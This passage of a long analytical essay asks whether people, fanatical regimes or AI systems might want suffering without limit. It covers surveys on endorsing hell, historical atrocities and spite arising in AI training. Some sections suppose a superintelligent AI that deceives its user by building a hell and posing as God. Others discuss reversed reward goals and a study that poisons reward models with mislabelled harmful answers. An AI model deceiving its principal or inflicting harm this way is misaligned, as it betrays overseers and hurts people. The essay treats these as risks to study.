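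The researchers hadn't recorded response times for individual questions, and they thought other ways of modelling carelessness would require assumptions they didn't accept. But they had designed the strict measure so that people clicking at random would rarely meet it. Three of the seven points on the scale count as agreement and one of the eleven durations is "Forever", so a random clicker would meet both conditions about 4% of the time, well below the lowest national figure.

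However, careless people don't always click at random. Someone who clicked the last option every time would probably have agreed with the statement and chosen "Forever". The check on percentages would catch him if he also typed 100% for both shares, but not if he answered those two questions more carefully. The researchers also report, as reassurance, that the share meeting the strict measure hardly changed when they put the excluded participants back. This is a little puzzling, because if those participants had been clicking at random, including them should have cut the share by roughly half. Either many of them had answered sincerely, or careless people tend to favour extreme answers. In the second case, some of the people who passed the checks may also have chosen extreme answers carelessly.

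The survey is decent evidence that a substantial minority will endorse eternal torture when asked, but it is weak evidence about the exact size of that minority, and weaker still about what any of them would do.

### How many people do the answers condemn?

More than half the participants thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said 7% or more. With eight billion people alive, 1% is 80 million and 7% is 560 million. If participants meant these percentages literally, they weren't all thinking of only a few famous tyrants. But some may have had trouble with percentages. To many people "1%" means "hardly anybody", and someone who wanted to condemn only a thousand of history's worst murderers would have had to type 0.0000125%.

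Even 560 million victims wouldn't be an astronomical number. A hell with that many people would be larger than any system of prison camps in history, but it would use only a tiny fraction of the capacity of a star that could support 10^25 minds, so its builder would have no need for more stars.

As with murderers, the total could become astronomical if the population grew. Someone who applied 7% to a civilisation of 10^25 people would condemn 7 × 10^23. The number condemned under the ratios in the hadiths would grow in the same way if a reader applied them to every future population. But the survey asked only for a share of the people alive today, so it doesn't show whether participants would apply the same percentage to a much larger population. It also didn't ask whether punishing 560 million people mattered more to them than punishing 56 million.

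Copying damned souls could raise the number punished without any new sinners, but nothing in the doctrines calls for it. In the traditional picture, God judges each soul once, and punishing a second copy would add punishment he did not order.

Duration is the most worrying of the three because the doctrines explicitly require it. If the 10^11 people who have ever lived survived for 30 years on average, they have lived about three trillion years in total. A hell with 560 million people would produce as many years of suffering in a little over 5,000 years. If it ran their minds a thousand times faster than human brains, it would take a little over five years, and it could then continue for as long as its machines had power. No machine could run forever, but this one could cause many times more suffering than all of human history without adding any victims.

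A wish for hell can therefore cause suffering on an astronomical scale even if it covers only a limited number of people, because the believer can want each of them to suffer without end. The critics' argument that people want to hurt only particular victims gives little reassurance here.

### Hell without religion

The survey suggests that religion alone doesn't explain why people want hell to exist. Most people in China are atheists or agnostics, yet the Chinese sample was in the higher group on all three statements. Althaus roughly estimates that 16–19% of Chinese participants consistently endorsed such statements, compared with 10–14% of Americans. Pakistan, which is overwhelmingly Muslim, was in the lower group along with mostly secular Britain.

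Some secular people may want humans to create a hell because they don't expect a divine one. Unlike a believer, an atheist can't expect God to punish a murderer who dies in comfort. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy whose only victim is Hitler. He imagines blinding, deafening and paralysing him and then giving him an agonising cancer. Sapolsky compares the result to the fires of hell, but insists he would never want to act on the fantasy.

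But we shouldn't make too much of the Chinese results. People who tell a survey that they have no religion may still hold religious ideas. Some Americans, for example, believe in hell but don't belong to any church. Chinese folk religion has its own underworld, Diyu, where judges sentence the dead to gruesome but usually temporary punishments. The researchers also recruited the British and American participants in the table through one company, Prolific, and those in the other four countries through another, Positly, so part of the difference between China and the West may come from who signs up for each.

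Across the whole survey, people who said they would do more for their religion than any of its other followers were more likely to want hell created (a correlation of 0.34). Religion may well strengthen a wish that many people have anyway and give them a ready-made idea of how to fulfil it.

### From belief to a built hell

To build a hell, someone would need the technology, enough power that nobody could stop them, and the belief that it was their job to do so. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes several ways a religious fanatic might come to believe this, but calls them speculative.

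One is that he might try to make scripture come true. People have acted on prophecies before. The Islamic State put great effort into holding Dabiq, a Syrian town of little military value, because a hadith names it as the site of a battle at the end of the world. Some Christian Zionists support Israeli expansion because they think it will help fulfil biblical prophecy. Yigal Amir assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently in part to make the Torah's predictions come true.

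These cases show that prophecy can move people to act, but they are poor precedents for building hell. Somebody has to fight the battle at Dabiq, so believers can help fulfill that prophecy, but in the scriptures God runs hell without human help. Believers can also reinterpret a prophecy. When the Islamic State lost Dabiq in 2016, it said the great battle was still to come.

A more basic difficulty is that someone who is certain that hell exists has no need to build one, since God will punish the wicked better than any human could. A builder would have to trust scripture enough to want the hell it describes, while doubting that this hell exists yet. People can believe both, since someone might think that hell will open only at the Last Judgment and that God wants the faithful to prepare it. But this theology is odder than ordinary fundamentalism, and other believers would probably condemn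 it.

Althaus and his co-authors also imagine a superintelligent AI that serves a religious fanatic by making his beliefs true. Today's chatbots tend to flatter their users, partly because the people who rate answers during training often prefer answers that agree with them. A far more powerful AI could instead change the world to match its user's beliefs. It might build the paradise described in his holy book, and also a hell, because he expected to see the damned from paradise. He might never order this or even learn that an AI had done it, because the AI could pretend that God had created both places, or that it was God.

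This is the most speculative route. The AI would have to be enormously powerful, willing to deceive the man it served, and willing to torture people to please him. Even then, since it was already deceiving him, it could satisfy him just as well with convincing images of the damned that felt nothing. Real people would suffer only if the AI wanted his beliefs to be true, not just to seem true to him. An AI could value truth in this sense while lying to him about who had built hell, but that would be a strange combination, and there is no evidence that ordinary flattery in chatbots leads towards it.

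Another, simpler danger is that people who tick "Forever" might think no harder about giving a powerful AI an order than they did about the survey. Althaus and his co-authors point out in a footnote that giving such an order might be as quick and abstract as answering a survey question. This would matter only if one of these people controlled such an AI and it obeyed.

The route that needs the fewest strange assumptions begins with a ruler who already hates his enemies and uses religion to justify what he wants to do to them. He wouldn't have to be a careful theologian or even entirely sincere. The rule that only God decides who goes to hell hasn't always restrained such people. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites a former Iranian official's account that guards raped virgin prisoners before executing them, to prevent them from going to paradise. If the account is accurate,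 men who claimed to serve God tried to control what happened to other people after death.

A ruler like this might also decide who counts as damned. In an earlier post, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus warned that a fanatic may regard everyone who doesn't share his ideology, and therefore most of humanity, as wrongdoers. A ruler who condemned 90% of eight billion people would have 7.2 billion victims, about thirteen times as many as the participant who chose 7%.

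## Do ideologies remove the limits on cruelty?

A ruler who condemned billions of people couldn't hate each of them for something that person had done, and he couldn't torture them all himself. He would need many helpers and a reason to hurt strangers. Ideologies have often supplied both. In the twentieth century, Nazi and communist governments got ordinary people to help kill millions of men, women and children they had never met.

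Strong convictions alone don't remove the limits on cruelty. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism as a combination of certainty, hatred and readiness for violence, and the danger shrinks if any of the three is missing. A Nazi who held his racial theories tentatively might change his mind, and a man who hated his neighbours but rejected violence would probably do no worse than insult them. Martin Luther King wanted radical change, but he listened to evidence and opposed violence.

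The essay's rough guess is that 500 million to a billion people, or 6–12% of humanity, are fanatics in this sense. The guess relies mainly on surveys, many ten to twenty years old, about whether people support violence for a cause. Some respondents may say they support violence without meaning to hurt anyone, and others may hide views they know are shocking.

### How a grudge becomes a policy

An ideology can turn cruelty against a whole category of people, although critics say that people want to hurt particular victims. Germany's Nuremberg Laws of 1935 classed anyone with three or four Jewish grandparents as a Jew, regardless of their beliefs or behavior. In the Soviet Union, the label "kulak", meaning a rich peasant, could be applied to a family with a couple of cows. An official could add a family to a list without ever meeting them, even if he might have liked them. A persecutor with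 a whole class of enemies, unlike someone with only one, can use extra resources to reach more of them.

Boredom, which critics also expect to end cruelty, matters less when cruelty is a job. At S-21, the Khmer Rouge's main prison in Phnom Penh, interrogators worked in shifts. If one of them tired of it, another could take over, so the cruelty could continue without any one interrogator staying interested. The number of victims depended on how many people the leadership sent there.

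People don't have to enjoy cruelty to carry it out if they think it is right. Althaus warns in *David Althaus's Shortform* that fanatics may believe it is morally good to make wrongdoers suffer. In October 1943, Heinrich Himmler told SS officers in Posen that most of them knew what it was to see a thousand corpses lying together, and praised them for enduring this and remaining decent. Someone who thinks this way can see his own disgust as a sacrifice.

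Members of a movement may also compete to prove their loyalty, and so keep finding new enemies. The Conversation's *History tells us that ideological purity spirals rarely end well* describes an escalation in which people earn greater rewards for holding more extreme opinions. Althaus and his co-authors fear that a member of such a movement who proposed merely executing enemies, rather than torturing them forever, might look like a traitor. Stalin had two successive heads of his secret police shot. Many of the prisoners at S-21 were Khmer Rouge members, and some had worked at the prison.

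These spirals have often ended because they frightened people who still had some power. French revolutionary courts sentenced about 17,000 people to death in 1793 and 1794, until Robespierre's colleagues, afraid they would be next, sent him to the guillotine. Mao eventually used the army to break up the Red Guard factions he had encouraged. For a purge to widen forever, its leader would have to be safe from his colleagues, as a ruler whose machines did the policing might be.

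A movement might inflict suffering even without enemies. Althaus and his co-authors imagine one that regards suffering as purifying and imposes it on its own members forever. They admit this is far-fetched, and most ascetics in history chose their own hardships.

### Counting the dead

Althaus and his co-authors counted 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, for a total of 266 million deaths. The ten deadliest account for 181 million of these, or 68%. They judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten, including the atrocities of Hitler, Stalin and Mao, as well as the Taiping Rebellion, a holy war in nineteenth-century China led by a self-proclaimed messiah. Of the other two, they blame the First World War mainly on rivalry between states and the deaths in the Congo under King Leopold II of Belgium mainly on greed.

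They also worked out the share of deaths caused by fanatics in events that killed more than 500,000 people. They attribute 174 million of the 253 million deaths in these events (69%) to fanatics and 40 million (16%) to people who weren't fanatics, which leaves about 15% in neither group. Nearly 80% of the deaths they attribute to fanatics occurred under totalitarian governments.

They tried to count only deliberate killing. They included the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s because they think Stalin made it worse on purpose, but left out the roughly 30 million people who starved in Mao's Great Leap Forward and the 25 to 30 million who died in famines in British India. Records of some nineteenth-century cases are too poor to separate out deliberate killing, so for those cases they also counted deaths from hunger and disease. They estimate that only about half the deaths in the Taiping Rebellion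 came from direct violence. They also split the Second World War into three entries, which helps to fill the top ten, though fanaticism would still account for most of the deaths if they merged those entries.

The basic finding looks robust, but it partly follows from the definition. Anyone who deliberately kills a million people is ready to use extreme violence and probably hates them, or has persuaded others to, so most mass killers will meet two of the three conditions for fanaticism. When one reader objected that the reasoning was circular, the reply was that greed, strategy or a leader's vanity can also lead to deliberate mass killing, as greed did in the Congo. That is true, but classifying the cases still depends heavily on the judgement of people who say they aren't historians. For example, one reader cited the killing of 500,000 to a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, with American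 support, as a crime committed in the name of liberal democracy. The reply attributed it to fanatical anti-communism.

They counted deaths, which is a bigger problem for the question of cruelty. They chose deaths because suffering is much harder to measure, and they acknowledge that a government can cause enormous misery without killing many people. North Korea has, by their account, killed "only" a few hundred thousand people in recent decades, but most of its 26 million people are very poor and live in fear of prison camps that use torture.

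### Conquest and unequal power

A commenter on the essay argued that ideology often accompanies atrocities that would have harmed just as many people without it. He wrote that the Mongols wanted an empire and had found a very effective way to fight, and that they didn't think their enemies were evil. European colonists likewise had better weapons than the peoples they conquered. He concluded that great imbalances of power cause atrocities, and that it would be safer to spread power out than to try to rid the world of fanatics. But he blamed ideology for the Great Purge, Stalin's mass arrests and executions of 1937–38, which he considered useless and self-destructive.

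One reply is that a pure conqueror has no reason to want anyone to suffer forever and may be willing to bargain. Another is that unequal power may not lead to more killing. Between about 1990 and 2015, the United States was far stronger than any rival, and wars between states were unusually rare. On this view, the values of whoever holds the power matter most.

Both sides are partly right. A conqueror may massacre one city to persuade the next to surrender, as the Mongols did, but he has less use for this instrumental cruelty once everyone has submitted. That supports the authors' reply. But their example of American dominance concerns power between states, while torture depends on a captor's power over a captive. That imbalance is almost total inside a prison, and it would be greater still between a ruler and a digital mind on his own computer. Fanaticism can give people a motive for torture,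 but they also need this kind of power over their victims.

An economic study, *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Eswaran, 2021), combines the two explanations by assuming that people commit atrocities to gain territory and that they care differently about "us" and "them". Using data from 1800 to 2020, Eswaran found that religion, ethnicity and political ideology were all associated with mass atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. We can't tell from these associations how many of the victims would have survived without the ideology. But if the model is roughly right, we can't single out land or hatred as the real cause, because hatred makes people readier to kill for land.

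Fanatics would also have to win power and keep it. Althaus and his co-authors think fanatics probably won't take over the world. They counted only three states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), which together have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. Fanatics make bad decisions because they reject evidence, and they drive talented people away, as the Nazis drove out Jewish physicists. But they are readier than most people to seize power by force, and they are hard to remove. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and it took foreign armies to overthrow Hitler and the Khmer Rouge.

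### Killing and tormenting

If fanatics wanted as much suffering as possible, we would expect the number of people they tortured to rise with the number they killed. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, caused between 1.5 and 2 million deaths. Their S-21 prison held at least 12,000 prisoners and perhaps 18,000. Nearly all of them died, making up about 1% of the deaths the regime caused.

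The comparison understates the torture, because the Khmer Rouge had nearly 200 other prisons and guards tortured people in many of them. But even if torturers held ten times as many people as S-21 did, those people would be a small minority of the dead. Most of the others died of hunger, disease and overwork, or in quick executions. Survivors remember officials telling them that keeping them was no gain and losing them was no loss. This indifference killed far more people than the torturers did. At S-21, a training text told interrogators that they were hurting prisoners to get answers, not for fun.

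In Stalin's Great Purge, the number of people tortured came much closer to the number killed. The secret police shot about 680,000 people in two years and tortured hundreds of thousands, largely to get confessions. Each person who confessed was supposed to name other conspirators, who would then have to confess as well.

Much of the killing followed quotas. In July 1937, Order No. 00447 gave each region a number of people to shoot and a number to send to the camps, mostly in round figures. The first limits came to almost 76,000 executions. Local officials, competing to look vigilant, asked for more. The secret police in Omsk, whose limit had been 1,000 executions, asked for 8,000, and Stalin agreed. By the time he halted the operation in November 1938, the police had shot about five times as many people as the order first allowed.

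This is an example of how, with delegation, the number of victims need not depend on anyone's feelings about them. But it doesn't suggest that the police wanted suffering for its own sake. Overworked interrogators sometimes forged signatures or tricked prisoners into signing blank pages instead of torturing them. The operation also stopped when Stalin ordered it to, even though some officers may have enjoyed their work.

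### Men who disliked the work

The best-known study of reluctant killers is Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992), about a battalion of German reserve policemen in occupied Poland. On 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Trapp, told them in tears that they had to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of the village of Józefów. He offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen of nearly 500 stepped forward. Others found ways to avoid shooting once it began, but Browning estimates that at least 80% of those ordered to shoot kept shooting until about 1,500 people were dead. That evening the men were shaken and angry, and they drank heavily.

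The men's superiors responded to their distress by making the work easier, and the killing continued. They gave much of the shooting to auxiliaries from Soviet territory and had the battalion load people onto trains for the death camp at Treblinka. By the end, the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and put 45,000 on the trains. Some of its members came to enjoy killing and volunteered for it. The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen, who studied the same battalion, thought Browning had made the men seem far too reluctant and had played down their hatred of Jews and their gratuitous cruelty.

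If Browning is right, a regime can turn people who hate the work into mass killers, while Goldhagen's account implies that the regime had to do less to make these men kill. On either account, the men's personal feelings didn't effectively limit the number of victims. But their superiors reorganised the work to kill more people with less strain on the killers, not to make each death more painful.

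### When the victims are gone

Most regimes that committed atrocities wanted to be rid of their victims or to use them. Benjamin Valentino's *Final Solutions* (2004) argues that leaders usually adopt mass killing to achieve some larger goal, often after trying other methods. Before the Nazis turned to systematic murder, they pushed German Jews to emigrate and considered deporting Europe's Jews to Madagascar. Stalin's labour camps took in about 18 million people between 1930 and 1953. Perhaps 1.6 million of them died there, and most of the rest eventually went home. The prisoners suffered immensely, but Stalin used the camps to produce timber and gold and to build canals, as well as to punish.

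Someone who wants a world without Jews, heretics or class enemies has no reason to keep them alive in order to hurt them, and even less reason to create more of them. At Treblinka, guards killed most people within hours of their arrival. Someone with this goal whose enemies were digital minds would delete them. That would be a terrible crime, possibly on an astronomical scale, but the victims would not be tormented endlessly.

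The danger is greater if a ruler wants his enemies to stay alive and suffer. Very advanced technology would weaken many of the practical motives for past cruelty. Nobody would need slaves to dig canals if machines did it better, and a ruler who could read a prisoner's memories wouldn't need to torture him for a confession. If such a ruler still inflicted suffering, it would be more likely that he wanted it for its own sake. Evidence of past cruelty that served no practical purpose therefore matters more than its share of the victims might suggest.

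### "Useless violence"

Primo Levi, an Italian chemist who survived Auschwitz, used the term "useless violence" for cruelty that seemed to have no aim except pain or humiliation. In *The Drowned and the Saved* (1986), he describes trains that carried people for days without water or a bucket for a latrine, although providing them would have cost almost nothing. Prisoners at Auschwitz had to lap up their soup like dogs until they could trade bread for a spoon, and the camp's stores held thousands of spoons when it was liberated.

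Levi also reports a partial explanation from Franz Stangl, who had commanded Treblinka. The journalist Gitta Sereny asked Stangl why the guards had humiliated people they were going to kill anyway. He answered that the humiliation conditioned the men who had to do the killing and made it possible for them to do it. Levi thought the only use of useless violence was to make the murderer feel less guilty by degrading the victim. So some of this cruelty made killing easier for the killers, and a computer wouldn't need that help.

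Still, Stangl had reason to make his camp sound more rational than it was, and his explanation doesn't fit every case. The guards who withheld spoons weren't about to shoot the people who needed them. Spectacular cruelty can also serve as propaganda. When the Islamic State burned a captured Jordanian pilot alive in a cage, it filmed the murder and released the video. But millions of people can watch one death, so anyone who uses cruelty as propaganda needs few victims.

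The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue in *Virtuous Violence* (2014) that most violence is morally motivated, meaning that the people who commit it usually feel they should, to maintain or restore a relationship as they think it ought to be. A father beats a disobedient son to restore his authority, and a man kills his sister because he thinks she has shamed the family. Fiske and Rai probably apply the idea too broadly, since many robbers just want the money. But it explains why someone may be violent without enjoying it, and why he may feel ashamed of showing mercy.

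Their account is somewhat reassuring about scale, because this kind of violence can achieve its goal. Once the son obeys, the father has no more reason to beat him. But a movement that considers its enemies irredeemable doesn't want a better relationship with them, and nothing they could do would satisfy it.

How an ideology portrays its enemies may determine whether its followers prefer to kill or torment them. *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2017) reports five experiments and surveys. People were more willing to harm strangers for money after reading descriptions that made those strangers seem less human, but the descriptions didn't make them more willing to harm strangers for behaving immorally. The researchers suggest that someone who wants to punish a wrongdoer needs him to be human enough to understand and feel the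 punishment.

If this is right, propaganda that compares people to lice mainly prepares its audience to exterminate them, while propaganda that portrays them as knowingly wicked is more likely to make its audience want to torment them. Nazi propaganda did both, portraying Jews as vermin and as cunning conspirators. The participants in these studies were ordinary people making mostly hypothetical choices, so we can't infer from them how a committed fanatic would behave. Still, an ideology that treats its victims as guilty seems more likely to lead to endless suffering than one that treats them as vermin.

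### Do fanatics care more about numbers?

Althaus and his co-authors suggest that fanatics may be more scope-sensitive than other people, which they consider arguably as plausible as the usual view of fanatics as short-sighted. Most people are content with a comfortable life and some influence over their surroundings, while Hitler wanted a thousand-year Reich, Osama bin Laden wanted a worldwide caliphate, and communists hoped for revolution in every country.

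These examples show ambition about territory and time, but not that anyone wanted more people to suffer. A caliph who ruled the whole world would have more subjects than one who ruled Iraq, but he might have fewer enemies left to punish. Moral aims can grow with a person's wealth more readily than selfish ones, but the particular aim matters, since wanting everyone to obey the true faith is very different from wanting as many heretics as possible to burn.

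There is better evidence that fanatics want to leave nobody out. In July 1944, when Germany was losing the war and badly needed its ships and trains, the Nazis deported nearly 2,000 Jews from the Aegean islands of Rhodes and Kos to Auschwitz, though these people posed no military threat. The Nazis wanted every Jew in Europe. If they had cared only about large numbers, they could have ignored two small islands.

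Someone who wants to harm every member of a group will put great effort into harming the last few. Once he has harmed them all, he has no use for more resources, just as a retributivist has none after punishing all the guilty. Fanatics could therefore want an astronomical number of victims if the enemy group were that large, and still more if they kept adding to it. Neither case requires them to want each additional victim equally, however many they already have, and no experiment has measured whether fanatics have such a desire.

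### Cruel leaders

A leader who was also a sadist might keep victims alive when a fanatic who wasn't sadistic would kill them. Althaus and Baumann argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that Hitler, Stalin and Mao all had strong traits of what psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for power or wealth), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing people, and Mao reportedly enjoyed watching torture. Hitler had men who had plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire while a cameraman filmed. According to his minister Albert Speer, he loved the film and had it shown repeatedly.

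Some of this evidence is doubtful. Other members of Hitler's entourage recalled that he showed little interest in pictures of the executions. The claims about Mao's pleasure come from a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, and many China specialists have criticised its use of sources. Althaus and Baumann warn that historians may look harder for sadism in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in those who did good. They also accept that political instability or extremist ideology might explain the atrocities better than personality does.

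Even if all the stories are true, they mostly concern particular people, such as the men who had tried to kill Hitler, whose deaths he wanted to see. As far as anyone knows, he never visited a death camp. His personal cruelty seems to have been directed at a few dozen or a few hundred people, as the critics would predict. His ideology gave him a reason to want millions killed, at Treblinka and elsewhere, even if he didn't enjoy their deaths.

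But ideology and sadism can reinforce each other. Althaus and Baumann cite research linking dark traits to political extremism and support for violence, and they suspect that people with these traits are overrepresented among leaders because they crave power and are often good at getting it. An ideology can let a sadist think of himself as a servant of justice, and a fanatic without much taste for cruelty may still promote sadists because they get results. How many people suffer then depends more on what the leader orders and permits than on his own appetite for cruelty.

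One man's influence on such a system can be very large. After Stalin died in March 1953, his successors released about 1.2 million prisoners within a few months. Lavrenty Beria, who had supervised torture for years as Stalin's police chief, forbade it in interrogations that April. Althaus and Baumann ask what would have happened if Hitler or Stalin had been able to copy his own mind onto a computer and rule forever. Ideology and delegation would still have given him victims, and no successors would have taken over to free prisoners or forbid torture.

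## Could a mind be made whose wish for suffering never runs out?

A dictator who copied his mind onto a computer would still get bored and still want things besides his enemies' pain. Critics rely on human limits like these, but a mind that somebody edited, designed or trained might not have them.

Such a mind is probably possible, but how likely anyone is to make one depends on how it would come about. A person might edit his own desires, someone might build a machine to carry out an unlimited punishment, an error might reverse a good goal, or ordinary training might happen to reward hostility.

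### Why a goal needs no ceiling

Human pleasures fade because evolution favoured brains that lose interest. An animal that enjoyed its hundredth mouthful as much as its first would keep eating when it should be drinking, mating or watching for predators. A chess program plays its ten-millionth game as hard as its first without being designed to, because nothing in it can tire.

Suppose each new victim gives a sadist 90% as much satisfaction as the one before. If the first gives 1 unit, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. At 99% the limit rises to 100, and at 100% there is no limit. Nobody knows how to adjust the many biological processes that determine how quickly pleasure fades in a human brain, but in an engineered mind the rate might be a single number in a file. A small change to that number, such as from 99% to 100%, would then make total satisfaction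 grow in proportion to the number of victims.

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defended a more general principle, the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). A very clever machine could want to prove theorems, make paperclips or cause pain, and its cleverness wouldn't by itself lead it to want something better. Some philosophers disagree because they think anyone who fully understood agony would see a reason to prevent it. Human behavior gives this view only limited support, since a skilled torturer may understand very well what his victim feels.

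The thesis is only about what is possible. As DiGiovanni notes, most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so a randomly chosen one is unlikely to be cruel.

Even an unlimited wish for suffering might not lead to victims. If designers trained a machine to produce high readings on some measure of suffering, it might learn to tamper with the measure, which would take less computing power than running a trillion minds. That depends on whether its goal was the suffering itself or the reading, and designers can't yet reliably control which goal a machine learns.

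If an AI did want the suffering, it might go on wanting it for much longer than a person would. DiGiovanni explains that an AI with final goals has a strong incentive to keep them, because it judges any proposed change by the goals it has now. An AI that wanted endless suffering would therefore treat boredom as a fault and try to prevent it, which a human sadist can't do.

### Editing one's own appetite

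Nobody can yet switch off their own boredom. Althaus and Baumann note that malevolent traits seem fairly stable over a lifetime, that genes influence them, and that no established treatment exists. But a sadist whose mind ran on a computer might be able to change his mind's workings directly, and he might start by removing whatever made him bored with cruelty.

If he wants pleasure, this would be an oddly roundabout way to get it. He could give himself the same pleasure without any victims and save the resources needed to run them. He wouldn't even need unfeeling stand-ins, because he could also remove his need to believe that anyone was in pain.

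Not everyone would choose this. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. He argued that most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things such as write a novel, not just feel that we have done them. A sadist in the strict sense may feel the same way about suffering. He wants it to happen, so a pleasant illusion would be a failure by his present standards.

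But he has little reason to make his wish unlimited either. Suppose the agent in the worked example whose cruelty has a ceiling owns a trillion units and considers adopting the linear motive. He would then spend all but a million units on victims. By his present values, he would lose about 13.8 in satisfaction from his other purposes and gain less than 0.01 from cruelty.

People sometimes end up where they would never have chosen to go by making a series of small changes. The sadist might first remove his boredom, because it is unpleasant, and then a little of the pity that spoils his enjoyment. Each change would look like an improvement to him at the time, and by the tenth he would no longer have the scruples he started with. This seems the most likely way for self-editing to go badly, but it would leave his other wants in place, so his appetite for suffering would probably grow without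 becoming limitless.

A reputation for revenge deters attackers, so a ruler whose enemies could inspect his mind might also make himself merciless on purpose. He would hope never to act on his wish for revenge, but it would have to be real to deter them, and he would carry it out if someone attacked anyway.

### Building a punisher

A man who wants his brother's killer to suffer could build a machine to torture the killer, but he would gain nothing from a machine that wanted everyone to suffer. It would compete with him for computers, and it might one day torture his family. He doesn't need a machine with wants of its own, since a simple program can repeat the same torment indefinitely. A maker with a bounded motive therefore has good reasons not to build a machine with a linear one.

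These reasons are weaker if his aim is ideological. Someone who believes that sinners deserve endless punishment, and that people must inflict it, might want a machine that never relents because he fears that he or his successors will. In a pilot survey by Althaus, 22% of religious participants expressed some support for creating hell. Althaus also guesses that there is perhaps more than a 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will control a non-trivial part of the universe and cause astronomical suffering indefinitely, but such a regime could do this without an insatiable machine.

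A maker could also leave out a limit by mistake. Suppose he wants justice and tells a powerful machine to minimise the number of guilty people who escape punishment. The machine can stop once every guilty person has been punished. If he tells it instead to maximise the amount of deserved punishment, it never finishes, and it has a reason to tempt people into crimes or create new criminals. The instructions sound similar enough that an angry maker might not notice the difference. Yet anyone able to build a machine that obeyed him exactly would probably have learned to word instructions carefully, and he would risk losing his own resources if he got them wrong.

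Althaus and Baumann also worry that AI systems could inherit some values or habits of malevolent people, such as a greater willingness to make threats and carry them out. Even an inaccurate copy of these traits could be dangerous, because a world designed for suffering would still be terrible with one torment missing, whereas a paradise can fail if its builder forgets one thing that people need, such as company.

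### Reversing a good goal

People trying to build a kind machine might accidentally build a cruel one. DiGiovanni calls this a "near miss". Most failed attempts to give a machine human values would leave it indifferent to suffering. A machine with almost the right values would care a great deal about suffering, but an error could make it want more suffering instead of less. A machine with a mistaken idea of happiness might also deliberately create as many minds as it could, all of them miserable.

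OpenAI had a harmless accident of this general kind in 2019. Its researchers were using people's ratings to train GPT-2, an early language model, to minimise outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug made the model maximise them instead.

The accident shows that a software mistake as small as a minus sign can turn a goal into its opposite, without any malice. It doesn't show that GPT-2 wanted anyone to suffer. People were rating text, which they can dislike for many reasons unrelated to cruelty, and the model had no way to act on the world.

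What a reversed goal would lead to depends on the original one.

| Intended goal | Reversed goal | When is the reversed goal fully met? |
|---|---|---|
| As little suffering as possible | As much suffering as possible | Never |
| As much happiness as possible | As little happiness as possible | When no happy minds are left |
| Answers that people rate highly | Answers that people rate poorly | When every answer gets the worst rating |

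A machine whose goal was to minimise happiness might kill everyone, but an empty universe would fulfil that goal. The case in the first row is worse, because a goal of minimising suffering is fully met when nobody suffers, but the opposite goal, maximising suffering, has no limit. DiGiovanni therefore warns that small improvements in matching AI to human values could raise the risk of a near miss, even though they make most other failures less likely.

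Developers currently train AI systems mostly on people's judgements of answers and on whether the systems complete tasks, not on the number of suffering minds. A complete reversal should also be easy to notice, because the system would fail its first tests. An error that affected only rare situations would be harder to catch.

However, accidentally swapping the "better" and "worse" labels on one batch of training data might do damage well beyond that batch. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) examined reward models, which score another model's answers during training. The researchers trained some of them on 1,000 pairs of answers about medicine, law, money and other everyday subjects, with the harmful answer marked as the better one. These reward models also came to prefer harmful answers to general questions on other subjects, while a similar preference for politeness did not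 make a reward model favour harmful answers. But a reward model that prefers bad medical advice only ranks text, and the experiment provides no evidence that it favours suffering as such.

### Training that rewards hostility

Training could also produce hostility even when all the code works as intended. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes how an AI might come to want to frustrate others as an end in itself. The paper defines spite broadly, including vengefulness and hatred of particular groups.

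Suppose developers have several AI agents play a game and keep only the one with the highest score. An agent can win by raising its own score or by lowering its rivals' scores, and a general wish to see rivals fail would help it lower theirs. Spite can also help an agent by frightening opponents into giving in, as vengefulness can among people. An AI that learns by imitating people might pick up vengefulness from those who retaliate even when it does them no good.

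A tendency to punish excessively could survive training if agents never have reason to punish during it. In the strategy game theorists call "grim trigger", a player cooperates until another player cheats and then punishes that player forever. If every agent in training adopts this strategy, none of them cheats and there is nothing to punish. The agents all do well, so training never corrects the harshness of their plans. They would seem cooperative until one of them met a cheat after its release.

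An agent like that might punish someone without end, but it would punish only those who cheated. The other pressures don't obviously lead an agent to want each additional victim as much as the last, either. An agent that wants to beat its rivals is satisfied once it is ahead, and training would not have rewarded it for creating new rivals just to frustrate them.

Indiscriminate cruelty is rare among people, which suggests that competition seldom produces hatred of everyone. But training an AI differs from evolution in many ways, so this is only modestly reassuring.

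Macé and colleagues suggest reducing spite in AI by scoring agents on their own results rather than their rank, and by removing spiteful examples from the training data. But developers may want an AI that can deter cheats, so they need to distinguish reasonable punishment from spite. Other agents might also offer worse deals to an AI that seemed less spiteful, though Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small. They aren't confident that anyone can reduce spite in an AI whose goals its developers have otherwise failed to control.

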